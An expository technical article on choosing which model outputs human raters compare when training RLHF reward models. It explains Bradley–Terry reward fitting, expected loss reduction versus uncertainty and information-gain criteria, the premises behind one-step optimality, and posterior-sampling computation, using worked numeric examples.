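# Expected loss reduction for choosing which model outputs humans label, and where one-step selection fails

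## How reward models are trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Further training then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a helpful tone. Human judgement is expensive, so someone has to choose which outputs people judge. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm makes that choice. One criterion it can use is expected loss reduction, which selects the label that should lower the model's future loss most.

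Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the procedure to large pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using it for stylistic text continuation and summarization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the procedure as one component of modern post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other components are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

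### The training loop

The loop begins with a set of prompts. For each prompt $x$, the language model randomly samples two or more responses, so researchers treat it as a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt. A rater reads the responses and picks the best one. Raters choose between responses instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

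Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

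When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. An output whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only measure relative quality.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Its parameters $\phi$ come from maximum likelihood: training looks for the values that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. With $n$ comparisons, writing $y_i^+$ for the chosen response and $y_i^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

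$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

If the reward model scores one response 1 point higher than the other and the rater prefers it, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If the rater prefers the other response, it adds 1.31. A wrong prediction adds much more when the gap between the scores is large than when it is small.

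The last stage trains the policy against the fitted scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something.

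This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\tau}$, in which a smaller $\tau$ gives reward differences more influence. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is about 7 times its value under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ when $\tau = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times when $\tau = 0.1$. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate this solution in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, substitutes the exact solution into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

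*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made this recipe standard. About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons, and the reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts. To save reading time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. Those comparisons overlap heavily, so 36 from one ranking are much less useful than 36 from different prompts. When the team shuffled the comparisons together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together as one training item.

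### What a budget limits, and what can be selected

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A language model's judgement costs under a cent. Developers still buy human labels, which by Lambert's rule of thumb are noisier than AI labels but less systematically biased. The leading laboratories also still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A smaller contract with a data vendor might cost $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. At ten dollars each, that buys 50,000 comparisons.

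The budget limits judgements. It hardly limits the number of responses that could go before a rater, since sampling text is cheap by comparison. ActiveUltraFeedback, a recent data-collection pipeline, shows how wide the gap can get. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, sample one response to each prompt from each of 30 language models. That makes 435 possible pairs per prompt, of which the pipeline sends one for comparison. It then works through the prompts in batches:

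1. generate the candidate responses;
2. predict a reward for each, with upper and lower confidence bounds;
3. select one pair per prompt;
4. obtain the preference and add it to the dataset;
5. retrain the reward model on everything collected so far.

A large language model acts as the rater in the experiments so that they can run at scale. Every prompt gets a label, and the only choice is which pair of responses to show the rater. Other schemes choose which prompts to label. When raters score single responses, for example from 1 to 5, the choice is which responses to score.

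The rater can also be chosen, because the value of a comparison can depend on who labels it. Liu and colleagues describe models that give rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$, so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ becomes $\sigma(\beta_j[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)])$. A rater with $\beta_j = 0$ picks either output with equal probability, so their label gives no information about the reward.

The *candidate pool* is the set of unlabelled items that could be labelled next. An *acquisition score* is a number computed for each candidate, and the highest-scoring candidate goes to the raters. Many such scores depend on a *posterior*, the learner's probability distribution over possible reward functions given the labels so far. To compute it, one starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and multiplies each function's weight by the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the observed choices,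 so functions that predicted those choices well gain weight. One simple acquisition score is the posterior variance of $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, which is large when plausible reward functions give very different values for this difference. Ordinary training produces a single reward function and no posterior, so practitioners need an approximation. Melikidze and colleagues use the spread of predictions across an ensemble of small networks.

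The variance score depends only on the candidate itself. Other scores estimate how a label would affect predictions elsewhere, which requires a *reference sample* of unlabelled examples that represent the cases on which the model will have to perform. Truong's course slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give a procedure of this type. For each candidate, one estimates how variable the model's predictions would remain after labelling it, averaged over inputs from the general population, and picks the candidate with the lowest average. The reference sample may be the same as the candidate pool or different from it. For example, a developer could select from a store of old response pairs while caring about the prompts that users will send next month.

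This setup, with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, is called *pool-based active learning*. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual practice as greedy, which means scoring every item in the pool, or a subsample if the pool is very large, and taking the best one. The baseline is random selection, which draws items uniformly from the pool without scoring them. For response pairs, this means drawing two responses uniformly from those available for the prompt. Settles compares random selection with uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose labels the current model predicts with the least confidence. In a toy problem built to illustrate the idea, with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a classifier trained on 30 random points gets 70% of the rest right, while one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling gets 90%. On a real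 task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% for uncertainty sampling and 73% for random selection.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Uncertainty is harder to define for preferences than for baseball and hockey. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties, pairs with a small difference in reward, are the most ambiguous and therefore informative to ask about. But a prediction near 50% can arise in two different ways.

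Suppose two responses explain a tax rule, and one contains an error that any competent rater would catch. A reward model that has seen almost no comparisons about tax may still predict a probability near one half that a rater prefers the correct response. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data *epistemic*. More labels remove it, and in this case a few would be enough.

A real prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift has two responses. One discusses factors such as style and personal preference in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Raters split because some people like detail and others don't. More labels would measure the split more precisely, perhaps as 60 to 40, but would not remove it, so this uncertainty is called *aleatoric*.

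The necklace example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined the individual judgements behind two preference datasets. Even after excluding pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference, the researchers found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read a sample of the disagreements and judged that over 75% involved things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, while a minority came from rater error. Disagreement is normal even in carefully run projects. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and when Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

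There is an exact way to separate the two. Let $p$ be the unknown share of raters who prefer the first response, and let $y$ be the next rater's choice. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses the standard identity

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(y \mid p)\big] + I(y;p),$$

in which $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that reaches 1 bit for a fair coin. The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain if the learner knew $p$ exactly. The second is the *information gain*, the amount that one more label should reveal about $p$. For the necklace, imagine a posterior certain that $p = 0.5$. Total entropy is 1 bit, all of it disagreement, and the information gain is zero. For the tax question, imagine a posterior split evenly between $p = 0.95$ and $p = 0.05$. Total entropy is again 1 bit, but disagreement accounts for only 0.29 of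 it, and a single label should yield the other 0.71. A score based on total entropy would rank the two pairs equally.

Lail tested the separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. A language model first predicted each die's results from a written description, and up to ten actual rolls then served as labels. As rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. On real human labels for pairs of sentences, labelling the most epistemically uncertain tenth of items removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 when items were ranked by total entropy. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so on that data counting labels worked almost as well as separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

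The score gap from an ordinary reward model is a poor guide to either quantity. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on their two datasets, once with majority votes and once with every individual judgement. Both versions favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

### How the setting differs from classification

Active learning developed around problems like sorting newsgroup posts, where the pool of posts to label is usually fixed. People judge the classifier by how many new posts of the same kind it labels correctly. Each label is used to train only that classifier and doesn't change what later posts look like.

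In RLHF, the reward model's scores are used to train a policy, and users see only the policy's responses. The policy also generates the responses that raters compare next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes reward modelling and policy training as steps that a developer can repeat, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the earlier supervised models. Ziegler and colleagues went further in one version of their experiments, sampling from the policy throughout its training and refitting the reward model 19 times. Melikidze and colleagues point out that standard methods still take the comparison dataset as given, but Lambert reports a working assumption among practitioners that the best preference data comes from recent versions of the model in training.

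## Expected loss reduction and the premises behind it

Roy and McCallum (2001) proposed expected loss reduction for text classification in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, because the popular ways of choosing labels optimized something other than accuracy on future documents. Uncertainty sampling can select outliers, which the classifier is unsure about but whose labels don't help it classify other documents. Methods designed to rule out as many candidate classifiers as possible can use labels to resolve differences that don't affect the error rate. Roy and McCallum instead estimated what the future error would be after labeling each candidate document, and requested a label for the document with the lowest estimate.

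### The 2001 algorithm

Let $\hat P_D(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier trained on the labelled set $D$ gives to label $y$ for document $x$. Its expected error on future documents is

$$E(D) = \int L\big(P(y \mid x),\, \hat P_D(y \mid x)\big)\, P(x)\, dx,$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution of labels, $P(x)$ is the distribution of documents and $L$ is a loss that measures how far the predictions are from the truth. Nobody knows either of the true distributions. Roy and McCallum substitute the unlabelled pool for $P(x)$ and the classifier's own predictions for $P(y \mid x)$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

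1. Train the classifier on the current labels.
2. Take a candidate from the pool and a label it might receive, add the pair to the training set, and retrain.
3. Estimate the retrained classifier's loss on the pool from its own predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other label the candidate might receive. Average the estimated losses, weighting each by the probability that the classifier from step 1 gives to that label.
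5. Do this for every candidate, and request a label for the one with the lowest average.

Step 3 depends on the choice of loss. Writing $\mathcal{U}$ for the pool and $D'$ for the enlarged training set, the estimates for log loss and for 0–1 loss are

$$\hat E_{\log}(D') = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_{y} \hat P_{D'}(y \mid x)\, \log \hat P_{D'}(y \mid x),$$

$$\hat E_{0/1}(D') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{U}} \Big(1 - \max_y \hat P_{D'}(y \mid x)\Big).$$

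The log-loss estimate is the average entropy of the predictions. The 0–1 estimate is the average probability that the classifier's most likely label is wrong, calculated from the classifier's own predictions. If there are two labels and the retrained classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the likelier one for a document, that document adds 0.47 bits to the log-loss sum and 0.1 to the 0–1 sum. At a probability of 0.99, it adds 0.08 bits and 0.01.

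Both estimates fall whenever the classifier becomes more confident, rightly or wrongly. Roy and McCallum acknowledged that this may seem counter-intuitive, but argued that the most useful labels usually agree with what the classifier already predicts for most of the pool.

Choosing one document to label from a pool of 1,000, with two possible labels, takes 2,000 retrainings and about two million predictions. Roy and McCallum made this feasible with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the words in a document as independent given its label, because adding one document to its training set changes only a few word counts. Naive Bayes also tends to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so they averaged the predictions of three classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the labelled documents. Choosing a document typically took under a second, and they estimated that a person needs at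 least 30 seconds to label one.

### Results on text

Their first test was to tell posts in a computer graphics newsgroup from posts in one about a windowing system. They split 2,000 posts equally between training and testing, began with three labelled posts from each group, and requested up to 100 more labels. At each step they scored 250 randomly drawn candidates, using all the remaining unlabelled posts to estimate the loss. They compared their method mainly with a committee method, which favoured posts that resembled many others in the pool and on which three classifiers disagreed. They averaged all results over ten runs.

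The classifier reached 89.2% accuracy with every training post labelled. Expected loss reduction reached 77.2% after 16 requests, while the committee method needed 68 to reach the same accuracy. On average, 9.8 of the first ten posts that expected loss reduction selected were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, which contain a lot of a newsgroup's typical vocabulary. The committee method averaged 5.8.

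The advantage shrank on a harder pair of newsgroups, about PC hardware and Microsoft Windows. Reaching 75% accuracy took 42 requests against 70 according to Roy and McCallum's text, or 45 against 72 according to a figure caption. In a third test, the classifier had to distinguish advertisements for one category of engineering job from those for five others. Expected loss reduction reached 82% accuracy after 5 labels, and random selection needed 36. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the data had 500 advertisements per category, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 83% if the test set kept those proportions.

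All these results come from the log-loss version. The 0–1 version did no better than random selection, even though it targets the accuracy that the experiments measured. Roy and McCallum reported this in a footnote and had no explanation. Later work explained that this happens because a single label often changes no predictions, which leaves the 0–1 score at zero.

### The Bayesian form

Comparing two responses is also a classification problem, with the pair as the input and two possible labels. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this equivalence in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to extend a selection method from classification to preferences. Expected loss reduction can be extended in the same way.

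Let $Y_i$ be the unknown answer to candidate comparison $i$, and $Y_j$ the unknown answer to comparison $j$ in the reference sample. The learner has a posterior over reward functions, which gives a probability to every combination of answers. For each reference comparison it makes a prediction $a$ and incurs a loss $\ell(Y_j, a)$. Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, define the score of candidate $i$ as

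$$S_i = \sum_j \Big( \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y_j,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Y_i}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y_j,a) \mid Y_i\big]\Big] \Big).$$

This is the loss the learner expects from its best prediction now, minus the loss it expects from its best prediction after seeing the answer to $i$. Bayes' rule replaces retraining, so the score can be estimated without fitting a new model for each candidate. Mussmann and colleagues use separate sets for the candidate pool and the reference sample, whereas Roy and McCallum used one set of documents for both.

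The score can never be negative. Suppose $a_j$ is the best prediction for comparison $j$ before the label arrives. The learner is free to keep $a_j$ afterwards, so its best prediction after any answer has an expected loss no higher than that of $a_j$:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y_j,a) \mid Y_i\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y_j,a_j) \mid Y_i\big].$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the possible answers gives $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_j,a_j)]$, the loss before the label, so the average loss can't rise. Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021) prove this for 0–1 loss in *Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier*. A particular answer can still raise the expected loss, because a surprising answer may leave the learner less sure.

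Roy and McCallum's plug-in version has no such guarantee. The proof relies on Bayesian updating, where the current prediction equals the average of the possible predictions after the next answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Ordinary retraining need not have this property. For example, a classifier might give the likelier label of some document a probability of 0.9 now, 0.8 after retraining on one answer to a candidate, and 0.7 after retraining on the other. Its estimated 0–1 loss on that document would rise from 0.1 to either 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the answer. This couldn't happen with a Bayesian learner, because no weighted average of 0.8 and 0.7 equals 0.9.

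The plug-in version also leaves out the current loss. This doesn't affect the ranking, because that loss is the same for every candidate, but it means the score doesn't show whether even the best candidate is expected to reduce the loss. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2015), in *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement*, put the current loss back and calculated the score with the true probabilities instead of the learner's. In one of their examples, points come from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between its estimates of the two centres. When that boundary is already in exactly the right place, every candidate has a negative score, because a new label can only move the boundary away. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the loss expected under the learner's own probabilities, which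 can't take into account that the boundary is already perfect.

*Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (Kottke, Herde and colleagues, 2020) corrects the plug-in version in two ways. First, it adds a few imaginary labels to every class, because the plug-in probabilities are unreliable early in training, when a single nearby label can push an estimate to 1. With one imaginary label in each of two classes, one real label gives an estimate of 2/3. Second, it evaluates the old and retrained classifiers with the same updated probabilities. The retrained classifier picks the most likely class under those probabilities, so the estimated gain in accuracy can't be negative.

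### Four criteria and four choices

Uncertainty sampling ranks comparisons by total entropy, and information gain removes the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement among raters. Query-by-committee methods train several models on the same labels and request a label where the models disagree most. Settles describes two measures of this disagreement. The first, vote entropy, is the entropy of the vote shares when each model votes for the label to which it assigns the higher probability. The second is the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the committee's mean prediction. If the committee members are random draws from the posterior, this average estimates the information gain, so only vote entropy gives a distinct criterion.

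Researchers have used both ideas for reward learning. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes two ways to choose which pair of recorded behaviour sequences a person should compare. One selects the pair on which an ensemble's reward estimates disagree most, and the other selects the pair with the highest information gain.

A small invented case shows how the criteria come apart. A developer is building a tax assistant and has four old response pairs that could go to a rater. The reference sample consists of comparisons about tax. The pairs are:

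- **Necklaces.** Every plausible reward function says that raters split evenly.
- **Sign-offs.** Two ways of ending an email differ slightly. The first response wins with probability 0.60 or 0.45, and the learner considers these equally likely.
- **Latin verse.** The first response wins with probability 0.95 or 0.05. The learner gives 70% to the higher value.
- **Tax rule.** The first response wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2, again with 70% on the higher value.

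The learner's uncertainties about sign-offs, verse and tax are independent. Reward functions that assign 0.8 to the tax pair assign 0.9 to each reference comparison, and those that assign 0.2 to the tax pair assign 0.1 to each reference comparison. Scores below are in bits, and the last column shows the expected reduction in log loss per reference comparison.

| Pair | Total entropy | Vote entropy | Information gain | Expected loss reduction |
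|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necklaces | **1.000** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-offs | 0.998 | **1.000** | 0.016 | 0 |
| Latin verse | 0.904 | 0.881 | **0.618** | 0 |
| Tax rule | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.236 | **0.139** |

Uncertainty sampling selects the necklaces, where a label would be useless. Vote entropy selects the sign-offs, because half the reward functions score one response higher and half the other, though all by small margins. Information gain selects the verse, where one label would remove nearly all of a large uncertainty. Expected loss reduction selects the tax rule, the only pair whose label would change any prediction in the reference sample.

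The 0.139 is the average fall in entropy over the rater's two possible answers about the tax pair. At present the learner gives the first response in each reference comparison a 0.66 chance of winning, which has an entropy of 0.925 bits. The rater has a 62% chance of preferring the first response in the tax pair, which would raise the 0.66 to 0.82 and lower the entropy to 0.674. If the rater prefers the second response, the 0.66 drops to 0.39 and the entropy rises to 0.968. Weighted by their probabilities, the two entropies average 0.786, which is 0.139 below the current value. Under 0–1 loss the expected error falls from 0.34 to 0.26, so the learner chooses the same pair.

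The verse could be a reasonable choice for a developer with other plans. If the reference sample consisted of Latin poems, expected loss reduction would select it too. Houlsby and colleagues give this dependence on the reference sample as a reason to prefer information gain, which requires neither a loss nor test cases. A developer may not know these in advance, or may want a model that does well across many of them.

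### Relevant and irrelevant information

Mussmann and colleagues make the difference between the two criteria exact. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown reward function. Once $\theta$ is known, the answer to one comparison says nothing more about the answer to another. It follows from the rules for mutual information that

$$I(Y_i;\theta) \;=\; I(Y_i;Y_j) \;+\; I(Y_i;\theta \mid Y_j).$$

The left side is the information gain. The term $I(Y_i;Y_j)$ is the part that helps predict reference comparison $j$. The remainder, $I(Y_i;\theta \mid Y_j)$, is information about the reward function that does not help with that prediction. For the tax pair, 0.139 of the 0.236 bits are relevant to the prediction and 0.097 are not. All 0.618 bits for the verse are irrelevant.

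Adding up the relevant part over the whole reference sample gives the expected loss reduction for log loss. The criterion is therefore information gain with the irrelevant part removed. Mussmann and colleagues show that the irrelevant part can dominate in a linear model, and information gain then selects the inputs with the largest numerical values. In their 14 image-classification experiments, expected loss reduction did clearly better than information gain in 4 and about as well in the other 10. The gap was widest when the first labelled images came from a different source than the test images, which is where a reference sample should help most.

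Under 0–1 loss, information about the right inputs can still be irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues built an example with a single input $x$ between −4 and 4. The probability of the positive class could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.99 near $x = 4$, and from 0.4 to 0.6 near $x = 0$. Information gain favours the ends of the range, where the uncertainty is larger. But the best prediction near 4 is "positive" whatever the exact probability, so learning that probability can't reduce the number of errors. Expected loss reduction favours the middle, where the better prediction is in doubt. Averaged over 1,000 runs, it had the lowest error for roughly the first hundred labels.

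### Other losses

Log loss and 0–1 loss are only two of the possibilities. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, start from any loss $\ell(z,a)$, where $z$ is the unknown quantity and $a$ is the prediction or decision. They measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available decision,

$$h_\ell[p(z)] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(z,a)],$$

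and select the label that should reduce it most. For log loss this quantity is the entropy, for squared error it is the variance, and for 0–1 loss it is the probability that the best guess is wrong. Every loss thus comes with its own acquisition score.

For most losses that score is impractical, because it requires solving a separate minimisation for every answer the rater might give. Huang and colleagues identify a broad class for which the minimum has a formula. These losses have the form $\ell(z,a) = w(z)\,D_\phi(T(z),a)$. The weight $w(z)$ makes errors on some values more costly than on others, and $T$ can put $z$ on a different scale first. $D_\phi$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function $\phi$ and its tangent:

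$$D_\phi(u,a) = \phi(u) - \phi(a) - \langle \nabla\phi(a),\, u-a\rangle.$$

With $\phi(u) = u^2$ this works out as $(u-a)^2$, the ordinary squared error. The best decision for any loss in the class is a weighted average of $T(z)$, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$h = \bar w\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(T(z))] - \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_w[T(z)]\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average that weights each value by $w(z)$, and $\bar w$ is the mean weight. If all the weights are 1, $T$ leaves $z$ unchanged and $\phi$ is the square, the formula gives $\mathbb{E}[z^2] - \mathbb{E}[z]^2$, the usual variance.

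In a test on a one-dimensional curve, Huang and colleagues requested 25 labels for ordinary squared error and 25 for a version weighted by $e^z$, which penalizes errors far more where the curve is high. They then measured both losses for each set of labels and for labels selected at random.

| Labels selected for | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | **0.34** | 107 |
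| Weighted squared error | 1.59 | **72** |
| Nothing (random) | 0.92 | 343 |

Each set of labels did best on the loss it was selected for. Labels selected for the weighted loss did worse than random ones on the ordinary loss, because almost none of them covered the low parts of the curve. Selecting with the score that matched the loss also worked best on three real regression datasets. On one of them, the researchers tried a loss that penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates, and selecting for the wrong loss often made results worse by a factor of ten.

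### The optimality argument

Roy and McCallum called their criterion optimal. Zhao and colleagues state more precisely that expected loss reduction is the best possible strategy when there is one label left to request. The same group repeats the claim in *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (2021). For a reward model, the argument depends on five premises.

1. **The effect of a label can be computed.** For every candidate and every answer a rater might give, the developer can work out what the model would then predict on the reference sample.
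2. **The loss scored is the loss that matters.** The developer wants to minimise the same loss that appears in the score, on the same kinds of cases as those in the reference sample.
3. **This is the last label.** The score measures how good the predictions would be straight after the answer, as if the budget then ran out. Being optimal over a series of labels would mean planning all of them ahead, as Huang and colleagues note about their own method.
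4. **The learner's probabilities are sound.** The score uses them twice, to weigh the possible answers and to estimate the loss that would remain after each.
5. **The pool and the reference sample do not depend on the labels.** Whatever the rater answers, the same outputs remain available to label and the same cases remain to be predicted.

Let $L_0$ be the current expected loss. Given these premises, the expected loss after labeling candidate $i$ is $L_0 - S_i$. Since $L_0$ is the same for every candidate, labeling the candidate with the highest score $S_i$ leaves the lowest expected loss, and no other selection method can do better on average. Random selection reduces the expected loss by the average score, which can't exceed the highest.

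A weaker conclusion holds when the scores are only estimates. Evans and colleagues consider a pool of two candidates whose estimated scores are right on average but have normally distributed errors. Choosing the candidate with the higher estimate picks the better one more than half the time, however large the errors are. If the errors are independent and the true scores differ by one standard deviation of the error, it picks the better one about 76% of the time.

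## Computing the score for a neural reward model

The optimality argument holds only if a developer can work out what the reward model would predict after each possible answer. Roy and McCallum did this by retraining, which is fast with naive Bayes. In a neural network, one more comparison can change every weight, so the developer has to train the whole model again.

Suppose 10,000 response pairs are waiting for labels. A rater can answer each in two ways, and the model has to be retrained for each possible answer, so choosing one pair to label takes 20,000 training runs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used a very small reward model, a network with three hidden layers on top of embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text). Retraining it on 10,000 comparisons took a few minutes on a GPU server. At three minutes a run, choosing one pair would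 take about six weeks. Choosing 50,000 pairs one at a time, with the pool kept at 10,000, would take a billion runs.

Faster hardware would only partly solve the problem, because training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same 10,000 comparisons therefore produce slightly different predictions. The effect of one extra comparison can easily be smaller than that difference, so a developer would have to average over many runs for every candidate to measure it.

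### Sampling reward functions instead of retraining

Mussmann and colleagues avoid retraining by drawing a set of models from the posterior once. They then calculate from those models' predictions how any label would change the expected loss. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the sampled reward functions. Under the $t$-th of them, the first response in comparison $i$ wins with probability

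$$p_i^{(t)} = \sigma\big(r_t(x_i,y_{i1}) - r_t(x_i,y_{i2})\big).$$

For a given reward function, the answers to two comparisons are independent, so the probability that the first response wins both is the product of two such numbers. Averaging over the samples gives

$$P(Y_i = 1, Y_j = 1) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i^{(t)}\, p_j^{(t)}.$$

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for one or both comparisons gives the other three probabilities. For log loss, those four numbers are enough to calculate the score:

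$$S_i = \sum_j \big[H(Y_i) + H(Y_j) - H(Y_i, Y_j)\big].$$

This invented example has four sampled reward functions, two candidates and one reference comparison. Each entry is the probability that the first response wins. A reward gap of 2.2 gives a probability of about 0.9, a gap of 1.4 gives 0.8 and a gap of 0.85 gives 0.7.

| Reward function | Candidate A | Candidate B | Reference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
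| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every column averages 0.5, so the learner currently gives each response an even chance of winning in all three comparisons. For candidate A, the probability that the first response wins both A and the reference comparison is (0.72 + 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.02)/4 = 0.34. If the rater prefers the first response in A, the prediction for the reference comparison rises from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. If the rater prefers the second, it falls to 0.32. Either way, the prediction's entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.904, so A scores 0.096. For B, the joint probability is 0.27, so the prediction moves only to 0.54 or 0.46 and the score is 0.005.

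A label changes the weights of the sampled reward functions but not the functions themselves. All four start with a weight of 0.25. If the rater prefers the first response in A, the weights become 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the weighted average of the last column is 0.68. Reweighting works as long as some of the samples resemble the reward functions that the new label supports, a restriction that retraining doesn't have.

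With two possible answers, the calculation comes down to a covariance. The joint probability exceeds the product of the two average probabilities by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)$, the covariance of the two columns, which is 0.09 for A and 0.02 for B. When the covariance is small, reference comparison $j$ adds approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)^2}{2\,\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)\,\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)}$$

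to the score, where $\bar p$ is a column's average and the unit is the nat (1.44 bits). For A this gives 0.093 bits, close to the exact 0.096. A candidate therefore scores well if knowing how a reward function judges it helps to predict how that function judges the reference sample.

With 10,000 candidates, 100 reference comparisons and 100 sampled reward functions, the arithmetic takes about 400 million multiplications, which a GPU can do in well under a second. Scoring the responses takes more compute, because each of the 100 reward functions has to score about 20,000 responses. If the functions share one frozen language model and differ only in a small network on top, the language model has to process each response only once.

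### Results on images

Mussmann and colleagues tested the estimator on seven image datasets, each with and without a difference between the first labelled images and the test images. They drew 100 samples by Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each prediction and treats each resulting network as a draw from the posterior. They used 100 unlabelled images as the reference sample. A more elaborate sampling method did not significantly improve the results.

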